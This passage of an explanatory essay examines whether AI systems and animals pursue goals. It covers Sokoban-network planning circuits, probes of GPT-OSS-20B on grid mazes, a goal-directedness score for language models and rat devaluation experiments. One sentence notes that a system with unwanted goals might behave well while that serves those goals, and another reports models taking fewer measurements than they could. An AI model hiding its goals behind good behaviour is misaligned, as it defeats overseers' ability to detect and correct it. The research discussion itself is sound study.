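Chess programs usually do this with a search procedure that engineers wrote. The Sokoban networks have no such procedure, and nothing in their design specifies where a box goes when the player pushes it. The design, which Guez and colleagues published in 2019, includes a memory that lasts from one move to the next, and it runs the same three layers of calculation three times before each move. The networks learn from reward alone. In the usual scheme, a network gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses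 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network by checking whether its activity contained information about the future. For each square of the board, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. The picture of the board doesn't contain the answers, because they depend on what the player goes on to do. Probes could read both directions from the network's activity at that square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, which is very few for solving a puzzle on its own. Similar probes trained on the picture of the board, as a control, did far worse.

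When the researchers drew the answers as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes formed over several rounds of calculation, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

If the network is planning, it should benefit from more time. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of calculation. The arrows matched the player's later moves better as the rounds went by. Extra time also helps these networks solve more levels, and this benefit appeared during training at about the time the probes began to work well.

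Better evidence comes from editing the plan. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the player normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the first square of the long route had an arrow pointing along it. An edit counted as a success only if the player went the long way and still solved the level. Depending on the layer, 90 to 99 per cent of edits to the player's route succeeded, as did 56 to 81 per cent of edits to a box's route. Random edits of similar strength succeeded 4 to 34 per cent of the time.

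Changing the arrows changes what the player does, so they are unlike the destination in a navigator's billing log. But the edits changed only the route, not the destination, so they show that the network represents a plan, which is slightly different from showing that it represents a goal.

### How local rules find a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of this design builds its plan. They studied one network in detail and found the same main components in four others they had trained separately.

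This network has 96 channels, each a map of the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. One channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which a box will later move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the plan can include pushing one box right from a square and later pushing another box down from the same square. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. The drop was 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

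Most of the planning comes from rules that look only at a square and its immediate neighbours. Every square follows the same rules. Suppose five squares lie in a row, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. The box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. A simplified version of the process goes like this:

1. Rules that respond to the colours in the picture put a "right" mark on square 1, where the box is, and another on square 4, next to the target.
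2. One rule copies a "right" mark to the next square on the right, and another copies it to the next square on the left. Square 2 gets its mark from square 1, and square 3 gets its mark from square 4, so the route is complete.
3. If a route has to bend, a weaker rule turns a "right" mark into a "down" mark on the neighbouring square. Because it is weaker, routes tend to run straight until something stops them.
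4. Walls produce negative values. The copying rules spread these back along the route as readily as they spread positive ones, so a route that runs into a wall disappears from its far end.
5. Where marks for different directions compete on one square, each weakens the others until only the strongest remains.

The fourth step lets the network back out of a dead end. In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, the marks there weakened, and a route in the other direction grew and joined the one coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the second wall positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box straight through the wall.

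The network usually takes the shortest route, but none of these rules measures length. Routes grow one square at a time, so a short one is normally completed first, and its marks then suppress the others. The researchers tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they filled in all but two squares of each route in advance, the network took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one. Saying that the network prefers short routes predicts what it does in ordinary levels, but the preference is an as-if goal that results from short routes usually being completed first.

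### Does a set of reflexes make a planner?

Each of these rules fits the definition of a reflex. The rule that copies "right" marks does so regardless of the result, whether the route leads to a target or to a wall. But the next move of the network as a whole depends on where a long series of pushes would end, and if they would end at a wall, the network makes a different move.

This is possible because the copying rule matches a fact about the game. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the rule moves the mark by the same amount. Each application of the rule predicts the result of only one push, but repeated applications predict the result of many. Dennett made a similar point with a chess player in the Game of Life, but his example was imaginary and needed an engineer to arrange the cells. Training on reward produced the arrangement in all five Sokoban networks that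 the researchers examined. The competition between directions appeared within the first 1 per cent of training.

So parts without goals can make up a planner. Eight channels respond mainly to things on the board, especially target squares, and routes grow from the targets as well as from the boxes, so the network represents part of the goal, which is where the boxes should go. The rules that start a route next to a red square are also part of the goal, but they are fixed in the weights. An experimenter could edit the target channels to mark an empty square and see whether the player delivered a box there. This would more closely match moving the goal signal in a fly's brain.

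Taufeeque and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal reasoning is very good, but there is little evidence that the network's goal differs from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, while the values in the plan channels don't record the length of a route, yet the network still takes short routes in ordinary levels. Nobody has yet given this network a test like moving the coin in CoinRun, which separates the rewarded outcome from another outcome that had always accompanied it.

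Knowing the mechanism can also prevent a wrong conclusion. The network trained on boards ten squares wide and can solve the level with the dead end on a board 20 squares wide, but it fails at larger sizes. It fails because the marks fade when a route is much longer than those in training. When the researchers strengthened the connections that maintain the marks, the network solved versions of the level up to 40 squares wide. Someone who saw only the failures might wrongly conclude that the network had never really planned, or that it had stopped trying. Some of its behaviour remains unexplained, including when it switches from one box to another and why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

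### A language model on a grid

A Sokoban network does one job, and researchers can inspect its channels one at a time, but language models are far larger and do many jobs. Arghal and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, and gave it a much simpler task than Sokoban. At each step the model received a grid as text, with letters for its own position and the goal, and symbols for walls and open squares. It reasoned in words before choosing one of four moves.

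The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes with a single path between any two points. The model chose one of the best available moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It always did so in completely open grids, and did so 66.6 per cent of the time in the hardest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The hypothesis that the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its moves, even after changes that leave the task equally hard.

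The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75 per cent figure is less striking given that 97.2 per cent of all moves were optimal and that a random move would often bring the model closer to the key too. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

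Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, which would make the key something like a proxy goal. But the instructions for these grids explained at some length how keys open doors, and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before opening a door. The model's attraction to the key could have come from the instructions rather than the training.

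### The map inside the language model

The researchers tested what the model represents by training probes to reconstruct the grid from its internal activity. They recorded this activity at formatting markers that come after the grid in the prompt, so the probes could succeed only if the model had carried information about the grid forward to those markers. Given a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid.

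A probe made from a small neural network got about 70 per cent of squares right, and 75.7 per cent on grids 11 squares wide. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, got 39.1 per cent on the same grids. The neural network probe nearly always labelled the true goal square as a goal, but it gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids. It also missed many of the walls.

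After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 per cent to 60 per cent, and it became worse at locating both the agent and the goal. Information about the next move, however, became easier to decode. Another decoder, which predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the reasoning and 66.49 per cent using activity from after it. For sequences of five moves or more, it did better with activity from before the reasoning, getting the first five all right in 7.3 per cent of cases. The model seems to represent a rough version of the whole route at first and then mainly the next step.

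The researchers took two precautions against the decoder working out the route itself. They had it predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its early guesses to work out the later ones. They also tried decoders of different sizes, and the largest did no better overall than the middle one, whereas a larger decoder would be expected to do better if it were solving the maze. The comparison with chance is less convincing. Guessing five moves independently gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts, but routes often run straight, so a decoder that had learned only to repeat its first move would do much better.

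Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's mistakes against the map that the probe recovered from it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. They took this as a sign that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of purpose. They may be right, but 82.5 per cent of all moves were right on the recovered map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. If the map accurately recorded what guides the model, it should predict the moves better than the real grid does. The researchers suggest that the probe's single best guess is too exact, since the model may be heading for a general area. Counting several possible goal positions did make more moves look right, but it would do so for almost any map, because more moves then qualify.

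### Unable, or not trying?

A system that fails to reach its goal may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given, and they calculate it as

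goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. Picking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and always picking the two tallest gives 17.5. The researchers first ask the model only to measure a block, to find out how accurate it can be. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured that well during the building task. Suppose the simulated towers average 17.3 cm, but the model's actual towers average 16.6. Its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.7. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if it measured no worse while building.

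Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of the model. The companies have since replaced these models, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

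The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. A model that was equally careless in both settings would appear to have little ability and to be using all of it. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement would serve that goal well. A low score could therefore mean that the model has little drive towards any goal, or that it is efficiently pursuing a different one.

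### What a probe leaves open

Giving a language model a goal is very easy. If someone moves the letter G in the text of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B will head for a different square. The text carries information about the target, it is separate from the weights that produce the moves, and changing it redirects the model. So if the prompt counts as part of the system, we can find a represented goal without looking inside the model, just as we can read the address typed into a navigator. Finding the G inside the model with a probe doesn't help to show what the model would pursue if the prompt didn't specify a goal, or if its training inclined it toward a different one.

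A probe may also find information that the system never uses, even in a network that really does plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the Sokoban player's next move either by directly editing the channels that hold its planned steps or by editing the activity that earlier probes had picked out. The direct edits worked 53.2 per cent of the time and the probe-based edits 20.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also relying on channels that were only correlated with the plan. For the routes of boxes, the gap was small, with direct edits working 86.3 per cent of the time and probe-based edits 82.5 per cent.

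In GPT-OSS-20B, the link between what probes find and what the model does is even weaker. None of 456 attempts to change its move by overwriting a single layer succeeded, and only overwriting every layer worked. In all 144 control cases, where the edit should have left the best move the same, the model's move didn't change, so the edits weren't simply scrambling the model. The map the probes recovered might still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves. The Sokoban results are more convincing because the researchers could edit the network's plan and predict which way the player would go.

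### Reading off beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious version of this research in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would list what an AI believes and wants as it works. An entry for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it thinks a certain queen move has a 0.8 probability of winning, and that its goal is now to make that move.

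Such a log would have to record the system's attitude toward a subject as well as the subject itself, because a network that represents an earthquake may represent it as something that has happened or as something to bring about. This is hard to do. The cheese channels map where the cheese is, but we can't tell from that map whether the network treats the cheese's location as a fact or as a target.

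Chalmers points out that most theories of what an internal state represents rely on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Probes test for information, though he concedes the objection that correlations are easy to find. Editing the state tests whether the system uses it. In his example, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activity that corresponded to a black piece on a certain square. When they changed it to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them.

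A further difficulty, according to Chalmers, is that researchers have to train each probe to detect something they have already thought of, so a log made from probes would leave out anything unexpected. This is a serious gap for goals, because researchers may not think to look for a goal that nobody intended the system to learn.

Friedman and Duede (2026) object to starting from a system's internals. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that one can't tell which mental state an internal pattern corresponds to without watching the system in many different situations. A lawyer may assume in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Either a belief or a working assumption would guide what she says and fit with the rest of her case, but outside the courtroom she would keep only the belief. A probe trained on one set of sentences can't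 detect this difference. Some probes fail under even smaller changes. One that was trained on affirmative sentences seemed to find which statements a model took to be true, but it failed on sentences containing "not".

Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied an ostrich feather on its own would be unlikely to discover flight. Biologists first saw that birds fly by flapping their wings, and could then ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede recommend that researchers begin the same way with language models, by varying the instructions, tools, training and earlier conversation to see what changes.

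The successful studies largely support Friedman and Duede. Before Mini and colleagues looked for cheese in the network, they knew that the mouse sometimes went for it, and Bush and colleagues defined a plan by the moves the player later made. But even a great deal of behaviour leaves some questions open. Watching the Sokoban player in ordinary levels would never have revealed that it has no measure of a route's length, and we can't tell from a chess program's wins whether it wants to win or to give checkmate. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with unwanted goals might behave well for as long as doing so served those goals. Friedman and Duede accept that looking inside has a place, though they think it can't be most of the explanation.

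The useless key would be a good case for combining the two. An experimenter could run the same grids with instructions that don't mention keys, then with a different letter for the key, and then with the key several steps out of the way. If the model stopped going for the key without instructions about keys, the prompt was the source of the behavior. If it still made detours for anything called a key, training would be the more likely source. The experimenter could then look for activity that appears only before a detour, and remove it to see whether the model goes straight to the goal.

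## A rat pressing a lever: experiments that separate habits from goals

Psychologists were arguing about whether reflexes can add up to a goal long before anyone could train a neural network and look inside it. Clark Hull of Yale University tried to settle the question in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). As in a geometry textbook, he stated six postulates, about how animals learn, and derived thirteen theorems from them. According to the theorems, animals will prepare for dangers that haven't arrived yet, show disappointment, and strive for goals. Hull didn't mention goals, expectations or consciousness in any of the postulates.

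Hull complained that neither side of the existing debate was entitled to its conclusion, because neither had derived it. The psychologist Albert Weiss had compared purposive behaviour to that of a raindrop, which nearly always reaches the sea by way of leaves, soil, brooks and rivers, and had said that human behaviour was only a more complicated case. The physicist Arthur Eddington thought that reflexes might produce a human machine but never a morally responsible person.

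### How a watering mouth was meant to act as a goal

Suppose a hungry rat makes a series of turns through a maze and eats the food at the end. Hull's main postulate was that if a stimulus is present when an animal responds, and a reward soon follows, the stimulus gains some power to produce that response again. The link is stronger for responses closer to the reward. The rat is hungry throughout, so its hunger becomes linked to every turn, and most strongly to eating.

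The rat can't chew or swallow until it has food, but it can salivate earlier, while it is still running. Hull called a part of the final response that can occur early, without the rest, a "fractional anticipatory goal reaction". Hunger is linked to eating, and salivating is part of eating, so hunger makes the rat's mouth water as soon as it enters the maze.

Another postulate is that every reaction produces an internal sensation. The rat therefore feels its mouth watering at each turn, food follows, and the feeling becomes linked to all of the turns. On the next run, hunger makes the rat's mouth water, the feeling helps to produce the right turns, and the turns lead to food. Part of the rat's response to food now occurs at the start of the run and guides the turns, as an expectation of food would. Hull believed he had found "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of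 guiding ideas". Gondra (2009) traces the idea to 1930, when Hull was trying to explain why goals seem to attract, a principle of the rival Gestalt school.

Hull also tried to derive James's mark of a goal, a fixed end reached by varying means. Suppose a rat has learned two routes to the food and prefers one. If someone blocks the preferred route, the rat tries it and fails, and its tendency to take that route weakens until it takes the other. The same watering mouth accompanies both routes, so for Hull the rat is striving for the same goal by different means. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, called such a set of routes a habit family. In one of his diagrams, the feeling of a watering mouth pulls the rat towards the first step of a short route with a strength of 8 units and towards the first step of a long one with a strength of 4, because the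 short route starts closer to the reward. As in the Sokoban network, short routes win even though nothing measures their length.

The derivation covers only routes the rat already knows. To explain detours in unfamiliar places, Hull supposed that rats learn a huge stock of interchangeable routes when they first run about in open space. To test this, he suggested raising rats in the dark, suspended in hammocks with their legs on miniature treadmills. These rats would have moved their legs without ever going anywhere, and he expected them to be worse at switching routes.

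Hull's fragment, unlike anything in Weiss's raindrop, comes close to a represented goal. It carries information about food, it is separate from the turns, and a thirsty rat would have a different fragment that prompts different turns. But researchers had trouble finding the fragment. In some experiments, dogs working for food started pressing a lever before they started salivating. Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed this research in 1967 and concluded that the timing of bodily reactions doesn't match the timing of behaviour closely enough for the reactions to be driving it.

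Hull's 1930 paper, *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, contains a possible defence of his theory. In it, he argued that movements that serve only as signals for later movements tend to shrink. He cited cats that Edward Thorndike had let out of a box whenever they licked themselves. After long training, the lick dwindled to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. Hull thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that such a movement could shrink to nothing and leave only a trace in the nervous system. But if an internal trace stands for food and guides the rat towards it, most people would call that trace an idea of food.

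### Rats that learned a maze without food

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that rats learn what leads to what, and that reward affects mainly how they use this knowledge. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth it made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

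The rats could hardly have learned fourteen turns from one meal. They had evidently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it until there was food. This is a serious problem for Hull's postulate that links form only near a reward. His defenders replied that the unfed rats had improved slightly, and that leaving the maze might itself have been a small reward. If so, weak links already existed, and the food made the rats keener to act on them. Hull later revised his theory so that the size of a reward affected how vigorously animals acted but not how strongly they learned.

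Extra keenness can't explain a choice between two kinds of reward. In an experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt that Tolman described in 1948, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. The experimenters then made some of them hungry and the rest thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats tended to choose the food arm and the thirsty ones the water arm. The rats had the same experience of the maze, so the difference must have come from what they now wanted. However, rats that were thirsty while they explored often failed to learn where the food was.

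Tolman called what the rats had learned a cognitive map. In the best-known test, he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered eighteen new ones fanning out. The most popular new path, which 36 per cent of the rats took, led almost directly to where the food had been. But a lamp had shone near the food during training, so the rats may have been steering by its light, as Braitenberg's vehicles do.

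Many writers treat Tolman's 1948 article as the point at which psychology began to explain behaviour by internal representations. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that they are reading later psychology into the article, and that Tolman was not renouncing behaviourism. Either way, his experiments introduced a useful method of changing what an animal wants after it has learned and seeing whether its behaviour changes at once.

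### Spoiling the food

Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams, psychologists at Cambridge, turned this method into the standard test for a goal. Dickinson defined an action as goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and on a desire for that outcome. Dennett also uses beliefs and desires to predict behaviour. Dickinson treated them as separate states inside the animal, so an experimenter should be able to change the desire alone.

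Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for either sugar or grain pellets and gave them the other food for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the food they had worked for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it produced no food. The rats that had learned to refuse the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

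Each part of the procedure excludes another explanation. The lever was absent when the rats felt ill, so they could not have come to dislike the lever itself. The control group was also ill, so the experimental group's lower rate of pressing cannot be explained by illness putting rats off food or the apparatus in general. Pressing produced no food in the test, so the rats could not learn on the spot that it now produced something nasty. They had to combine two things they had never experienced together, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is bad. The experimenters later let the rats press for food again and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

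An animal may also have to learn what an outcome is worth to it. Bernard Balleine reported in 1992 that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever after he had fed them, unless they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Evidently, being full doesn't lower the value a rat places on pellets until it has eaten them in that state and found them less appealing.

In a later experiment, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a hanging pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. Attraction to an object the rats connected with good food would not explain this, since both foods came from the same pole. Hull's mechanism could still explain it if each food had its own fragment of the eating response, linked to its own direction. On Hull's account, the rat pushes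 because it is already anticipating the food, while on Dickinson's it considers pushing and then anticipates what that would bring.

### Why earlier rats had failed

Before 1981, every attempt to show this effect in rats pressing a lever had failed. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, attribute the failures to the reward schedule. The earlier experiments used interval schedules, under which a press produces food only if enough time has passed since the last pellet. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, under which every press has the same chance of producing food.

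The schedules differ in how much a rat gains by pressing faster. On a ratio schedule, each press delivers a pellet with probability n, so a rat that presses B times a minute gets nB pellets a minute. When n is 0.1, doubling the rate from 20 presses to 40 doubles the pellets from 2 to 4. On an interval schedule, a common approximation of the pellet rate is B/(tB + a), where t is the average wait for a pellet to become available and a is a constant. If t is half a minute and a is 1, the same doubling raises the pellets only from 1.82 to 1.90. Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat keeps a running record of recent presses and pellets, and learns that pressing causes pellets to the extent that the two rise and fall together. On an interval schedule, pellets hardly vary with presses, so the rat forms only a weak belief that pressing produces them.

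In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared rats on ratio and interval schedules, matching them in one comparison for the share of presses that produced food and in another for how often food arrived. Both times, devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio groups but not in the interval groups. Eric Garr and colleagues reported in 2020 that goal-directed control on interval schedules doesn't depend on the correlation between pressing and food, so although the difference between schedules is well established, its explanation remains in dispute.

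### From goal to habit, and sometimes back

Training can also make an action insensitive to its outcome. In 1982 Adams trained some rats to press a lever until they had earned 100 sugar pellets, and others until they had earned 500. He then turned rats in both groups against the pellets and tested them without food. Those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much. Psychologists therefore call the overtrained pressing a habit, an action that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Before the rats were turned against the pellets, assuming that they wanted pellets would have predicted both groups' behaviour equally well.

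Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found that different brain regions support the two kinds of pressing. They trained each rat briefly on one response and extensively on another, then devalued the food by letting the rat eat its fill. Normal rats cut back on the briefly trained response but not the other. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area near the front of the brain, cut back on neither. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex cut back on both.

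The rats with prelimbic damage still pressed the lever for food, so an observer who never devalued the food would have had no reason to think they lacked a goal. The same two researchers later trained normal rats until pressing was a habit, then temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again, so they had kept their knowledge of what pressing led to while the habit overrode it.

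Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, likewise link the prelimbic region to goal-directed actions and the infralimbic to habits. In 2005 Sean Ostlund and Balleine found that damaging the prelimbic cortex before training abolished goal-directed pressing, but damaging it afterwards did not. The region seems to help the rat learn what its actions lead to, with other regions then using what the rat has learned, so it is probably not where the rat keeps its goal.

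However, overtraining does not reliably produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Rescorla found in 1985 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Having a choice during training seems to help keep pressing goal-directed. Perez and Dickinson describe rats trained with two levers, each delivering a different food on an interval schedule. These rats pressed less for whichever food had lost its value, even when only one lever was available in the test, while rats trained with a single lever did not. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports the reverse of the usual sequence, with rats' pressing insensitive to devaluation at the start. Researchers have had similar difficulty creating habits in people by overtraining.

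Part of the problem is that researchers infer a habit when rats with an aversion to the food press as much as rats without one. The two groups could also appear to press equally if the aversion were weak, the groups were small, or the rats didn't connect the pellets that had made them ill with those they had earned by pressing. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) shows how to check whether the aversion was weak. Twenty rats learned which of two levers to press in response to each signal, and half of them then developed an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. When pressing produced no food, both groups pressed about equally. When it produced pellets again, the averse rats pressed much less. This shows that they disliked the pellets, but that the dislike affected their pressing only when they were receiving pellets.

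### Stored values and search

Since 2005, many researchers have followed Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan in describing the two kinds of control as two ways of calculating. A habit-like, or model-free, learner stores one number for each action, a running estimate of how much reward that action has brought. A goal-directed, or model-based, learner stores a model of what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses it to calculate an action's value when needed.

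Suppose pressing the lever produces a pellet half the time, a pellet is worth 10 to the rat, and exploring the cage is worth 2. After plenty of training, the model-free learner has stored a value of 5 for pressing. The model-based learner multiplies 0.5 by 10 and also gets 5. Both learners press the lever, since 5 is more than the 2 they would get from exploring.

Now an experimenter makes the pellets sickening, in another cage, so that a pellet is worth −4. The model-based learner multiplies 0.5 by −4, gets −2, and explores instead, without having to press even once. The model-free learner still has its 5, because it changes that number only after pressing, by the rule

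new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

In a test with no food, each press multiplies the stored value by 0.9, so the value falls below 2 after nine presses, whether or not the rat still likes the pellets. If the lever did deliver pellets, the average press would bring −2 for the rat that no longer liked them, and its stored value would fall below 2 after about six presses, while the rat that still liked them would go on pressing. This difference would make a pure habit learner appear to care about its goal. Adams and Dickinson avoided that mistake by withholding the food.

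The stored 5 resembles the critic's estimate in the CoinRun network. It records how good pressing has been but contains nothing about pellets, so an experimenter can't change it by changing the pellets. The model-based learner has a separate entry for what a pellet is worth, and changing that entry redirects its behaviour. The entry therefore meets the criterion for a represented goal, and an experimenter can edit it from outside the animal by devaluing the pellets.

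An animal might still be better off with stored values much of the time. Search takes effort, and the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step ahead. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain uses whichever method it currently estimates to be more reliable. Stored values are unreliable at first because they build up slowly, which would explain why animals often shift from search to habit with training.

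### A choice in two steps

A devaluation test gives one result per animal and is hard to repeat. In 2011 Daw and colleagues published a task that tests for planning on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and B has the opposite odds. On either screen the person makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so it helps to keep learning.

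Trials with a rare transition help distinguish a simple model-free learner from a planner. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on blue, and wins. The model-free learner credits A with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. The planner raises its estimate of blue's value and favors B, which is more likely to lead there. If that estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while pink's stays at 0.4, A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61.

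The seventeen volunteers tended to repeat a first choice that had won, as a model-free learner would, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as a planner's would. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two methods. Many other researchers have used the task, and some have adapted it for rats and mice.

### Habits that look like plans

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner can produce the planner's pattern without planning. They simulated several kinds of learner on versions of the task, including a simplified one like those used with animals, in which the second step offers no choice and the better place alternates between the two.

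One of their learners has only stored values, but it describes its situation more richly. It stores separate values for A and B depending on where it ended up on the last trial and whether it won there. With practice it learns four habits, such as "after a win on blue, choose B". It never consults a model of where A and B lead. After a first choice of A, the three learners lean towards these next choices:

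| What happened after choosing A | Simple stored values | Planner | Habits that include the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | A | A | A |
| Pink (common), no win | B | B | B |
| Blue (rare), win | A | B | B |
| Blue (rare), no win | B | A | A |

Another of their learners infers from recent wins which place is currently the good one and has a habit for each possibility. It also looks like a planner. Even simple stored values can mislead researchers who only count how often a subject repeats its choice. When pink is often rewarded, a simple learner will usually have come to prefer A already. A win after a common transition is then partly a sign that the learner had chosen its preferred option, which it would probably have chosen again whatever it learned from that win.

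More detailed analysis can detect some of these imitations. For example, a planner uses what happened several trials ago, while the learner with four habits is affected only by the last trial. Changing the structure of the task works better. In 2021 Akam, Costa, Dayan and others reported a version for mice in which A and B sometimes swapped destinations. "After a win on blue, choose B" is then right only some of the time, so a fixed set of such habits no longer works. When the researchers briefly silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the transition a mouse had just experienced influenced its next choice less, but the reward it had just received influenced that choice as much as before.

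Experimenters can also mistake planning for habit. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who misunderstand the two-step task can plan with the wrong model and so appear to act partly from habit. When the researchers explained the task more thoroughly, their volunteers behaved almost entirely like planners. Behaviour on the task therefore depends on how the subject understands it, and the standard analysis assumes that the subject understands it as the experimenter does.

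### What a test of behaviour has to include

Block's imaginary machine held a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a table. Akam's four habits form a very small table of the same kind and, unlike Block's, are easy to learn. Any finite record of choices could have come from a large enough table, so a behavioural test can't rule out habits altogether, only those the subject has had a chance to learn.

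Outcome devaluation does well by this standard. A rat that has never been ill after eating a pellet has had no chance to learn a habit of leaving the lever alone when pellets have made it ill. This advantage shrinks with repetition, because a rat that went through fifty devaluations with fifty foods might learn such a habit. The two-step task consists of hundreds of similar trials, and animals often practise it for weeks, so it is well suited to forming elaborate habits.

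In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported training a network with a memory on the two-step task, using only model-free learning. After they froze its weights, it behaved like a planner. The weights could be described as a sophisticated habit, but the network's internal activity tracked the task, which let it respond correctly to rare transitions. Whether this counts as planning depends on what that activity represents, which can't be determined from the network's choices alone.

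Removing the door from the language model's grid was a kind of devaluation test because it made the key useless, and the model sometimes failed it. But even a model that always ignored the useless key would be harder to interpret than a rat that stops pressing. Experimenters know nearly everything that has happened to the rat, whereas the model was trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it probably about keys without doors.

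## A person making coffee: whether human goals reduce to routines

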